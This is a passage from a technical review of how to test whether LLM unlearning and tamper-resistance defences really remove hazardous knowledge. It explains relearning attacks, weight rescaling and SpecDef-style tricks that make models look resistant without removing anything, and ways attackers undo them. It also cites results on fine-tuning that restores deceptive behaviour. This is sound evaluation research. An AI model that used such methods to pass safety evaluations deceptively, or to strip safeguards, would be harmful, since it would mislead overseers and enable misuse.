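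### Budgets, thresholds and broken models

A model can resist relearning throughout a test, then relearn after slightly more training. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) measured how often a model deceived after an attacker had trained it on a few deceptive examples. One version deceived about 3% of the time after ten examples and 88% of the time after 25. Deception is a behaviour and may return faster than hazardous knowledge. Still, an evaluator who stopped at ten examples would have certified a model that an attacker could make deceptive again with 15 more.

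The threshold can change which methods look best. At the lowest learning rate in the WMDP-Bio comparison, seven defences tied because accuracy did not reach 60% with any of them. With a threshold of 45%, RMU, NPO, SimNPO, RepNoise and NPO-SAM would have failed, leaving only GradDiff and TAR. The learning rate can also change the order. At the second-lowest rate, GradDiff lasted 223 steps and TAR lasted 126, but at the highest rate GradDiff lasted 50 and TAR lasted 66. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole curve of accuracy against steps for every learning rate, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

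Some papers report how far the score rises after a fixed attack instead of the time to a threshold. A small rise can mean that the knowledge is gone, but it can also have other causes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked eleven Llama models after unlearning on WMDP. RMU's accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Some models barely changed because unlearning had done nothing to them, so there was nothing to recover. Others recovered little because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities.

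Collapse prevents misuse because a broken model is useless to an attacker, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count it as a successful defence. But they stop counting steps when a model collapses as well as when it recovers, so a count of 10 steps can mean either a very fast recovery or a collapse. Only the final score shows which happened. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing defences, avoids this ambiguity by measuring both harmfulness and general ability after each attack.

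### When slow recovery is evidence of removal

If the knowledge is still in the weights, an attack only has to restore access to it, which should take few steps and bring back even facts the attacker never had. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker has to teach every fact separately, and facts held out of the attack data should stay lost. Slow recovery is therefore decent evidence of removal when the same attack can restore hidden knowledge in another model, accuracy on the held-out facts stays near guessing, and R takes about as long to learn the same facts.

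The main weakness in this argument is that a developer can slow training without removing anything. Deeb and Roger already listed methods that aim to do this as a problem for using relearning time as a measure. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent one, BECON, which looks for weights where the loss on harmful data is nearly flat, so that each step of an attack achieves little. After a relearning attack with 60 samples from WMDP-Bio, BECON scored 0.64 on a measure of how well unlearning had held, compared with 0.37 for a baseline. The attack was small, since the fastest recovery of any unlearned model in the ten-defence comparison used about 120 questions. A better score on this test also doesn't show that the model knows less.

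An evaluator could test for this kind of obstacle by teaching the model something new and harmless. If the model learns that slowly too, the defence has probably made the whole model hard to train. But BECON aims to slow only harmful training and leave useful fine-tuning largely unaffected, so a model with such a defence could learn new harmless subjects at normal speed and still contain the hazardous knowledge.

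## Can relearning speed change while the model's behaviour stays the same?

Two sets of weights can give the same output for every input and still learn at very different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show this with a model that has only two weights, f(x) = abx, where x is either 1 or −1. An attacker wants the model to output x, so ab has to become 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

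a ← a + η(1 − ab) · b
b ← b + η(1 − ab) · a

The model always outputs 0 whether its weights start at (0, 1) or (0, 0). From (0, 1), a single gradient descent step with η = 1 takes the weights to (1, 1), which matches the target exactly. From (0, 0), both changes are zero, so the model never learns at any learning rate. This obstacle exists only for gradient descent. Anyone who can edit the file can set b to 1, which leaves the outputs unchanged and lets the model learn the target in one step.

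The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the weights aren't zero. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by it leaves ab unchanged, but it changes the fraction of the gap between ab and 1 that a small step closes, which is roughly η(a² + b²).

| a | b | ab | Share of the gap closed by one step at η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 50% |

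The ranking depends on the learning rate. At η = 1, the weights (0.1, 1) reach ab = 1.09 in one step, close to the target, while (0.01, 10) overshoot to about 90 and get worse from there. An attacker who tunes the learning rate for each pair can get close to the target from either in about one step.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain many weights that can be rescaled like this. Their attention layers compute a "query" and a "key" for each token and use them only in products of a query with a key. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α therefore leaves every output unchanged.

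Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give a general rule for such changes. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns the weights θ into Aθ without affecting the loss. Gradient descent from the new weights then follows the same path, in the old coordinates, as

θ ← θ − η · P · ∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ.

If A multiplies one group of weights by α and divides another by α, then P divides the updates to the first group by α² and multiplies the updates to the second by α². With α = 10, the first group learns a hundred times more slowly and the second a hundred times faster. This is exact for plain gradient descent, but other optimisers need their own analysis.

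### Zero information and one-step recovery

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

I(S; Z) = Σ P(s, z) · ln[ P(s, z) / (P(s) · P(z)) ]

This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and Z and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when Z carries no information about S. If S is a fair coin flip and Z determines it, the value is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

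Filtering aims for zero mutual information between the hazardous dataset and the trained weights, while unlearning often aims for zero mutual information between the right answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. Achieving either one does not guarantee that relearning will be slow.

Neither does, because mutual information doesn't change under any reversible transformation of Z. Transforming Z can't add information about S, and transforming it back can't either, so the amount must be the same before and after. Let γ be any quantity with this property, and suppose a certificate promises that a model with value γ takes at least B(γ) steps to relearn. All the rescaled versions of the model have the same γ, so the promise must hold for every one of them:

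B(γ) ≤ the recovery time of the fastest version.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call this a certificate ceiling. The ceiling does no harm if every version is slow to relearn, so they also construct a case where it is as low as possible. The model is f(x) = ax with a = 0, and the right answer is x. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², its gradient at a = 0 is −1, and one step of size 1 brings the loss to zero. If the developer trained the rest of the network only on safe data, the weights contain no information about the hazardous dataset either. Both kinds of mutual information are then zero, and the attack takes one step. A bound that uses mutual information alone therefore can't guarantee more than one step, at least for any class of models and attacks that includes this example.

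The task in this example is very easy because the model only has to pass on an answer that is already in its input. But real models can be in a similar position. For example, the arithmetic oracle of Lee, Foote and colleagues learned multiplication quickly because it could already add.

The ceiling doesn't affect Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts, which checks only whether the weights still contain those facts. Even if the weights contain no information about the facts, that can't limit how quickly an attacker who already has the facts can teach them to the model.

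The order of the training examples can also change recovery time while the amount of information stays fixed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues consider a model with one weight that sees a single hazardous example, labelled 1 or −1, among many harmless examples labelled 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5 if the hazardous example comes last, and within a millionth of zero if it comes first of twenty. You can read the label from the weight's sign in both cases, so the information is the same. But an attack with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 12 steps to bring the loss down to 0.01 if the hazardous example came last, and 19 if it came first. In their experiments with a 160-million-parameter language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data came later in training, though they didn't measure the information there.

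### Which other measures have this ceiling

Rescaling the weights leaves every output probability unchanged, so the ceiling applies to any measure computed from outputs. Even if an evaluator showed that the KL divergence between M and R is zero on every prompt, that result could not guarantee a longer recovery time than that of the fastest-relearning model with those outputs.

| Measure | Changes when someone rescales M's weights? |
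|---|---|
| KL in either direction, total variation and max divergence between outputs | No |
| Le Cam deficiency, for outputs or for the weight file | No |
| Benchmark accuracy, forget-set loss, leakage over many samples | No |
| Mutual information between the hazardous facts and the weights | No |
| Straight-line distance between the weights of M and R | Yes |
| (ε, δ)-closeness of the weight distributions of M and R | Yes |
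| Recovery time under one fixed attack | Yes |
| Shortest recovery time over all rescaled versions | No |

Rescaling also leaves deficiency for the weight file unchanged, because a kernel that imitates M can apply the rescaling as its last step. Often it doesn't change the results of tests on activations either. Rescaling queries and keys doesn't alter the activations that one layer passes to the next, so a classifier trained on those activations scores the same before and after.

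A measure that does change while behaviour stays the same isn't necessarily better. The weights (0.1, 1) and (0.01, 10) are 9 units apart but compute the same function, so a distance between weights can be large or small for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A developer could make measurements comparable by agreeing to publish weights in a standard form, for example with queries and keys of equal size, but an attacker could rescale the published weights before training.

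(ε, δ)-closeness of the weight distributions does handle rescaling, because rescaling is post-processing of the weights. But it still only limits how much better an attack works on M than on R.

### Rescaling the filtered models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested the argument on two models released by O'Brien and colleagues, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates of four questions each, and held out the other 100. Then they repeated this attack on rescaled copies. The figures are averages over three random seeds, except in the last column, which gives medians.

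| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The filtered model, as released, relearned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model removed this difference on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model instead made it the slower of the two. Neither change altered the model's outputs before the attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the filtered models' resistance to relearning is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", and that filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

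The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The matching scores of 69.3% and 68.9% are on questions the attacker trained on, where a model can improve by memorising. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, compared with about 15 before. With three seeds and 100 questions, the remaining gap could be noise, but so could much of the improvement.

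The comparison is also uneven. By the logic of the ceiling, it should be between the fastest versions of the two models. The experiment included a slowed version of the unfiltered model but no accelerated one, which might have been faster again. All the runs used plain gradient descent on small batches at a single learning rate, and a tuned rate or another optimiser could change the ranking. The attack was also far shorter than the original one on research papers. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues do limit their claim to these runs and this budget.

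The experiment does show that a difference in recovery time between two models under one attack isn't enough evidence that the slower one lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues last revised their paper in February 2026, before the rescaling results, and don't appear to have replied since. A useful reply would repeat their long attack on several rescaled versions of both models.

### From 280 steps to 25

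In a second experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They then made it unlearn two of the topics by pushing its activations on those articles towards activations from the other two. Its accuracy on the unlearned topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier reading the model's last layer could extract an estimated 0.115 nats of information about the topic, down from 0.457 before unlearning. This was slightly less than it could extract from a network with random weights.

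The unlearned model took an average of 252 steps to relearn the topics, while a copy that had never learned to sort news took 75. By this measure, unlearning made the model more than three times as resistant as one that never had the skill. But when the researchers rescaled the queries and keys of one unlearned model, its recovery time dropped from 280 steps to 25, a third of what the untrained copy needed. The rescaling didn't change the model's outputs or activations, so an evaluator relying on relearning speed would have reached opposite verdicts about two versions of the same model.

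This comparison used one seed, and nobody rescaled the untrained copy. Rescaling might have made that copy learn faster too. The attacker could choose among three learning rates, and the highest worked best both with and without rescaling, so a still higher rate might have helped the original version catch up with the rescaled one.

Another of their experiments shows how much a learning rate can explain. They attached a small trainable part to a frozen language model and set it to output zero for every article, which makes the mutual information exactly zero. A scale factor s controlled how strongly the input reached the trainable weights.

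| Scale s | Median steps to 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.01 | over 500 |

Training at scale s with learning rate η is mathematically the same as training at scale 1 with learning rate ηs². An attacker who faces s = 0.01 can therefore raise the rate 10,000-fold and recover the skill as quickly as at s = 1. A slowdown that affects all trainable weights equally doesn't protect against anyone who tunes the learning rate. To survive tuning, a slowdown has to affect some weights much more than others.

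### Slowing a model without changing its outputs

Gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 2/L, where L is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Suppose a loss has curvature 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another. At a learning rate of 1/10,000, the error in the flat direction shrinks by 0.01% per step, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. A rate large enough to shrink that error much faster would make training diverge in the steep direction.

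SpecDef, a method from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, deliberately changes relearning speed while keeping the model's behaviour nearly the same. It multiplies the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) of some weight matrices by α, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. Even with α at one billion, benchmark scores changed by at most about one percentage point.

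They applied SpecDef to the ELM model from their comparison of ten defences. With α at 10,000, every run at all five learning rates collapsed after about ten steps. Three optimisers designed to account for curvature or the geometry of the weights also failed once α was large enough. Smaller multipliers sometimes made training faster. With Muon, one of those three optimisers, the model reached 29% after 765 steps without SpecDef, but averaged 53% in fewer than half as many steps with α at 1,000.

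SpecDef removes no knowledge. Every divergence between the ELM model's outputs with and without SpecDef is zero, up to rounding. A developer could therefore apply it to a model that still has a hazardous capability and report that standard relearning attacks fail. Trying to teach the model something harmless would expose this, because SpecDef blocks training on every subject.

### What an informed attacker can undo

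Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that such a defence can guarantee little. Let V be the largest singular value in a network with n layers. An attacker can reduce it to V^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers, without changing the function the network computes. If V is one million, k = 2 reduces it to 1,000 and k = 3 reduces it to 100. Each time the developer multiplies V by 100, the attacker needs at most n more layers to bring it back to 100. The number of layers the attacker needs to add therefore grows only logarithmically with the developer's multiplier.

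The measurements fit the theorem. When SpecDef had altered a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, adding one layer restored relearning at α = 100,000, and adding three restored it at α = one billion. Undoing SpecDef took more compute when it had altered every layer. For a 360-million-parameter model, the attacker had to enlarge the protected model about fourfold at α = 100,000 and tenfold at α = 10 million, and at the larger size a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. But before SpecDef, ten training steps had been enough to remove that model's refusals, so attacking even the enlarged model would take little compute.

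The theorem gives an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs, and an attacker may need fewer. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to merge SpecDef's added layers back into the originals, which wouldn't enlarge the model. They also leave out attackers who distil the model into a new one, which SpecDef doesn't protect against because it preserves the model's outputs.

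The limit applies beyond SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about the data and the other parts of the network, they prove that inflating weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without bound while keeping the outputs unchanged. They distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. Slowing training could stop a customer from accidentally removing a model's safeguards, but it would not stop a state that wants help with a weapon.

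### Guarantees from curvature

Could a certificate use curvature directly, since it does change when someone rescales the weights? Earlier work on "immunising" models relied on the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a loss shaped like a bowl and a suitable learning rate, a classical result says that

(distance from the solution after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · (distance at the start)².

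With a large κ, the right-hand side falls very slowly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the attack can still be fast, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance from the solution. In the example with curvatures of 10,000 and 1, κ is 10,000. If the model starts with an error only in the steep direction, one step at a learning rate of 1/10,000 removes it completely.

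A certificate needs an upper limit on the attacker's progress, which Nguyen and colleagues derive. For a bowl-shaped loss and full-batch gradient descent, the loss remaining after t steps is at least a slowly shrinking share of the starting loss, minus a term that sums the squared gradients over those steps. The attack is therefore slow when the condition number κ is large and the gradients stay small throughout. Their method, BECON, tries to achieve both. In a test where 20% of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, the model fine-tuned without a defence gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious requests. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%.

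The bound is hard to use as a certificate because it depends on gradients that arise during the attack. A developer can measure the gradient at the released weights, but the attack soon changes them. Rescaling the weights can also change the gradient without changing the model's behaviour, so a gradient that is small at the published weights may be large in an equivalent version. For example, f(x) = abx is the same function at (a, b) = (0.01, 10) as at about (0.316, 0.316), but its gradient with respect to a and b is more than 20 times as large at the first point.

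BECON's protection faded when Nguyen and colleagues gave the attacker only harmful data and more training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

Raising the learning rate fivefold had a similar effect, increasing BECON's figure from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

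Other work on curvature also depends on assumptions about the attacker. Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed SpecDef in July 2026 with *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified attack assumptions. They also prove a curvature result that gives an upper bound on how long an attack can take, but a certificate would need a lower bound. They argue that a certificate would have to limit the attacker's progress along every path the attack could follow.

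### The fastest attack in a stated class

The shortest recovery time over a stated class of attacks describes the model, and not just the form of its weights, only if the attacks include rescaling the weights and adding layers, as well as changing the optimiser and learning rate. If they include every rescaling, a developer can't lengthen that time by publishing the weights in a form that is slower to retrain.

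R should also be tested with the attack that works fastest on it. Otherwise the comparison could be misleading, as it may have been for the filtered models. Relearning should be measured in computing time rather than steps, because an attacker who enlarges the model needs fewer steps, but each one takes longer.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) do part of this by choosing the fine-tuning learning rate and schedule that work fastest against each model. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazard and trained models of up to one billion parameters on web text from which the most heavily medical documents had been removed. For some models, they also used gradient ascent on a portion of the removed documents throughout pretraining. The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. At the largest size, this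 took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million after filtering and gradient ascent.

The slowest model to recover had trained on some of the removed documents. Its weights depend on those documents, unlike the filtered model's, so the model with more information about the hazardous data relearned more slowly. Some of the twentyfold difference could come from the form of the weights, since Glarou and Jaggi did not test adversarial modifications exhaustively. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's pretraining.

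## Which measurements have predicted recovery in benchmarks?

Measuring recovery time properly takes many fine-tuning runs for every model. An evaluator could skip most of these runs if a measurement that takes little compute, made before any attack, predicted recovery time. Unlearning researchers use dozens of measurements, and a few groups have tested these measurements by applying them to models whose training history they know.

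### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared twelve measurements on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning*. TOFU has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, and the forget set was 400 of these 4,000 pairs. The researchers fine-tuned 30 one-billion-parameter Llama models that learned the forget-set facts and 30 that didn't. A measurement could separate the two groups by the style of the training text instead of the facts, so they varied the style. Some models learned the facts from paraphrased answers or biographies, and some of the models that didn't learn them trained on the same questions with wrong answers or on biographies of real celebrities.

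A measurement's faithfulness is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher on it than a randomly chosen model without them. A faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means the measurement separates the two groups perfectly. With 900 pairs, a faithfulness of 0.95 means the measurement ranks about 45 of them the wrong way round.

Their other criterion is robustness, which they tested on a pool of roughly 400 unlearned models from eight methods. For each measurement, they kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness and whose scores fell on the "unlearned" side of the measurement's threshold. They then fine-tuned these models, and a reference R, for one pass over the whole forget set. The relearning score is

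(rise in the measurement for R) / (rise in the measurement for M), capped at 1.

If the measurement rises by 0.1 for R and by 0.3 for M, the score is 0.33. M has regained the facts three times as fast as R learned them, so M probably still had some knowledge that the measurement didn't detect when it was used to classify M as unlearned.

Extraction strength did best overall, with a faithfulness of 0.92 and a relearning score of 0.68. It is the fraction of the correct answer that the model can complete word for word after being given the beginning. If a model can finish a 20-token answer after seeing 5 tokens, its extraction strength is 0.75. The truth ratio was more faithful, at 0.95, but its relearning score was only 0.43. It is p/(p + w), where p is the probability of a reworded correct answer and w is the probability of a similar wrong one.

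None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had gone through unlearning, so none contained knowledge that someone had suppressed. This omission matters for safety because a model can pass every test of open knowledge and still contain hidden facts in its weights. Some of the models had learned the facts as biographies and were then tested with direct questions, which makes the test harder but doesn't fill this gap. The group with the knowledge should also include a model like Deeb and Roger's, which had birthdays deliberately hidden in its early layers.

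### The Unlearning Depth Score

Extraction strength and the truth ratio both depend on what a model outputs. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a measurement that uses the model's internal activations. In activation patching, two models process the same text, and one model's activations at a chosen layer are copied into the other, whose later layers finish the computation. If the receiving model can still produce an answer from the copied activations, they must have contained enough information for it.

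The Unlearning Depth Score uses three models: the original, the reference R and the candidate M. The evaluator follows five steps for each question.

1. Give the original model the question and its correct answer, and record the log probability of each token in the key phrase, such as a name or a place.
2. Copy R's activations into the original model at one layer, at the positions where it predicts those tokens, and record how far the average log probability falls. Repeat for every layer.
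3. Keep the layers where it falls by more than 0.05. The original model holds something at these layers that R lacks.
4. Repeat the copying with M's activations in place of R's.
5. At each layer kept, divide the fall for M by the fall for R, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. The score is the average of these ratios, weighted by the fall for R.

A score of 1 means M's activations are as unhelpful as R's, and a score of 0 means M's activations still contain the whole answer. The model's overall score is the average over questions.

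One printed example is a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer, "historical fiction", which is the genre an author writes. The table shows every second layer.

| Layer | Fall with R's activations | Fall with M's activations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

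The score over all layers is 0.209, so most of the answer was still there. The logit lens, an older technique, gave this model 0.801 on the same question. It converts a layer's activations directly into word probabilities using the original model's output layer. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the activations so that the output layer couldn't decode them, although the layers in between could still use them.

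Lee, Kim and Jo checked the scale with models trained on part of the forget set. A model trained on half of it scored 0.496 at one billion parameters and 0.455 at eight billion, close to the ideal 0.5.

### Twenty measurements on 150 models

They then repeated the *OpenUnlearning* comparison with 20 measurements and 150 unlearned models, again using TOFU and a one-billion-parameter Llama. They changed the relearning score so that it also falls when M relearns more slowly than R:

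1 − |rise for M − rise for R| / (|rise for M| + |rise for R|)

Rises of 0.3 and 0.1 now give 0.5, regardless of which model has the larger rise. The table lists eight of the 20. The Fisher measure compares how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on each weight in M and in R. CKA compares the overall arrangement of the two models' activations.

| Measurement | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization |
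|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.900 | 0.968 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.234 | 0.996 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 | 0.959 |
| Membership test based on the loss | 0.902 | 0.519 | 0.935 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.770 | 0.970 |
| Fisher | 0.712 | 0.946 | 0.583 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.853 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.013 | 0.997 |

A relearning score of s means one model's rise is (2 − s)/s times the other's. For a single model, a score of 0.900 would mean a ratio of 1.2, 0.770 a ratio of 1.6, and 0.234 a ratio of 7.5. These ratios are only a guide because the figures in the table are averages over models.

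The truth ratio scored low because many models that looked unlearned by this measurement changed at a very different rate from R once training began. A good truth ratio before the attack therefore does little to predict what happens after it.

A high relearning score is weaker evidence because it describes how the measurement changes, not how the capability returns. A measurement that never changed would get a perfect score, because M and R would agree exactly. Dorna and colleagues therefore combine robustness with faithfulness. The relearning score alone would rank the Fisher measure, at 0.946, above the depth score, even though the Fisher measure is poor at distinguishing models with the facts from models without them.

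The relearning score comes from one pass through the forget set at one learning rate, and it doesn't measure recovery time, such as the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. The rows of the table also describe different sets of models, because each measurement is used to select its own "unlearned" models.

Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that the depth score is stable enough for developers to skip exhaustive testing after relearning and quantization, but their evidence doesn't establish this. To support it, they would need to attack all 150 models with tuned learning rates, record each recovery time, and check whether models with higher depth scores took longer to recover. This would be a natural next experiment, since they already have the models and the scores.

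Even a strong correlation wouldn't make the depth score a guarantee. Rescaling a model's queries and keys can greatly speed up recovery, as it did for BERT-Tiny, without changing the score. A developer could also raise the score by scrambling activations. Copying scrambled activations into the original model lowers the probability of the answer, just as missing knowledge does, and the score can't distinguish the two because each ratio is capped at 1.

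The average over questions can also be misleading. One model trained to say "I don't know" had a depth score of 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles. Lee, Kim and Jo think "I don't know" works as a partial denial of a yes-or-no answer but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name.

### Recovery through quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, which are scaled to fit a small group of weights. This rounding can accidentally undo unlearning. For example, if the levels near a weight are 0.01 apart and unlearning moved the weight from 0.0321 to 0.0334, both values round to 0.03 and the change disappears. If most of the changes from unlearning are this small, quantizing the unlearned model produces nearly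 the same model as quantizing the original.

An attacker can quantize a model with no hazardous data, no training and very little skill, and many people who download open models do it routinely. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model that had passed a privacy test for unlearning failed it after quantization. The effect is strongest for models unlearned at a low learning rate, because their weights have changed least.

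The size of the problem depends on the models and measurements. Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned at their lowest learning rate. On those models, the loss-based membership test, which is meant to detect whether a text was in the training data, had a quantization score of 0.48, so its value roughly doubled when they quantized the models. Lee, Kim and Jo used a wider range of learning rates and a different formula, and the same test scored 0.935. Extraction strength scored 0.970 in their comparison, which corresponds to a change of about 6%.

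Rounding a model's weights is post-processing, so an (ε, δ) bound on the weights covers it, but a bound on outputs doesn't, for the same reason it doesn't cover fine-tuning. An evaluator who has only tested a model at full precision should repeat the tests on quantized copies, which takes much less work than a relearning attack.

### Models that see images

A measurement that predicts recovery in general should do about as well on another benchmark. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the same kind of comparison to models that process images as well as text, using the seven-billion-parameter model LLaVA and a benchmark of personal profiles with pictures. The table compares relearning scores for the four measurements that all three studies included.

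| Measurement | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.43 | 0.234 | 0.992 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the correct answer) | 0.48 | 0.203 | 0.964 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.70 | 0.642 | 0.789 |
| Membership test based on the loss | 0.57 | 0.519 | 0.703 |

The truth ratio and ROUGE rank near the bottom in the studies on text and near the top in the study with images. Part of the difference may come from the scoring formulas and the amount of relearning, and the studies also use different pools of unlearned models. Still, a measurement chosen for its rank on TOFU could behave quite differently elsewhere. In the study with images, BLEU, which also counts overlapping words, had the best overall result, with a faithfulness of 0.910 and a relearning score of 0.988. Even so, counting words is probably not the right way to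 certify the loss of a hazardous skill.

### Before and after an attack on WMDP

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* is more relevant to prediction because it reports accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions before and after an attack. The attacker fine-tuned each model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, or roughly 60 steps. The table shows results on WMDP's biology questions for the five unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama that had forgotten something without collapsing. The original model scored 69.8%. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer other answers over the ones it is meant to forget.

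| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% |

Before the attack, the scores ranged over 37 percentage points. Afterwards they were all within about one point of each other and of the original model. The methods that looked best, because their models scored lowest before the attack, therefore allowed the largest recovery. On this evidence, benchmark accuracy before an attack does not predict accuracy after it for these methods and this attacker. A stronger attack would be unlikely to change that conclusion, but a weaker one might have revealed differences in how fast the models recovered.

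The paper also tested whether an internal measurement predicts recovery. It used a version of the Fisher measure that does not require R and measures how much the model's sensitivity to each weight, on hazardous text, changed between the original model and M. Across eleven attacked models, larger changes went with larger recoveries in accuracy (rank correlation 0.65).

This correlation is of limited use. Three of the eleven models had hardly changed, so they had almost nothing to recover. If every model that still works returns to the original accuracy, the amount recovered equals the amount that unlearning had hidden, and the measurement predicts only how much a model appeared to forget. A prediction would have been useful for the five models in the table. The rank correlation among them is −0.3, but five models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

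The Fisher measure helped identify the three models that recovered little because unlearning had severely damaged them. Their sensitivity to ordinary Wikipedia text had also changed by 11% to 15%, compared with about 2% or less for the five models in the table. Their scores on a general-knowledge exam, which had fallen to about 25%, would also have revealed the damage.

### Distance between weights

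Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers regained forgotten images after training on the retained ones. Models recovered less when unlearning had moved their weights further, so the distance between the weights before and after unlearning predicted resistance to relearning. The researchers used this finding to design unlearning methods that push the weights away from their starting point.

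The finding fits other results. When Lee, Foote and colleagues trained two students to match the same oracle, the one that started from the original weights relearned much faster. Quantization can also restore a removed capability when the weights have moved only a little. It seems plausible that a model that has stayed near its original weights needs only a small change to recover its original behaviour.

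Weight distance would be easy to defeat as a certificate, though, because a developer could increase it by rescaling queries and keys. It may therefore stop predicting recovery once developers have a reason to increase it. A more robust measure would be the shortest distance over all rescaled forms of the model. The experiments also used image classifiers and individual training images, so the result may not hold for language models.

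### Forget quality, KL, total variation and deficiency

TOFU's own score, forget quality, is a comparison of distributions between M and R. The evaluator computes the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with M and once with R. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test then compares the two lists. For each possible threshold t, it takes the share of questions whose truth ratio is at most t under each model, and it finds the t at which those shares differ most:

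KS = max over t of |share for M − share for R|

The test converts this gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, so a high score means the test detected no clear difference.

Like total variation (TV), the KS gap is the largest difference in probability over a set of events, but the KS test allows only events of the form "the truth ratio is at most t". The gap can therefore never exceed the TV between the two distributions of truth ratios, and it may be far below the TV between the models' full outputs. It also ignores which question each ratio came from. If M knows one fact and R happens to guess another, their lists of ratios can be identical. With 40 questions, the gap can reach about 0.3 before the p-value drops below 0.05. High forget quality is therefore compatible with the heavy leakage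 that Gupta and colleagues found under adversarial prompts.

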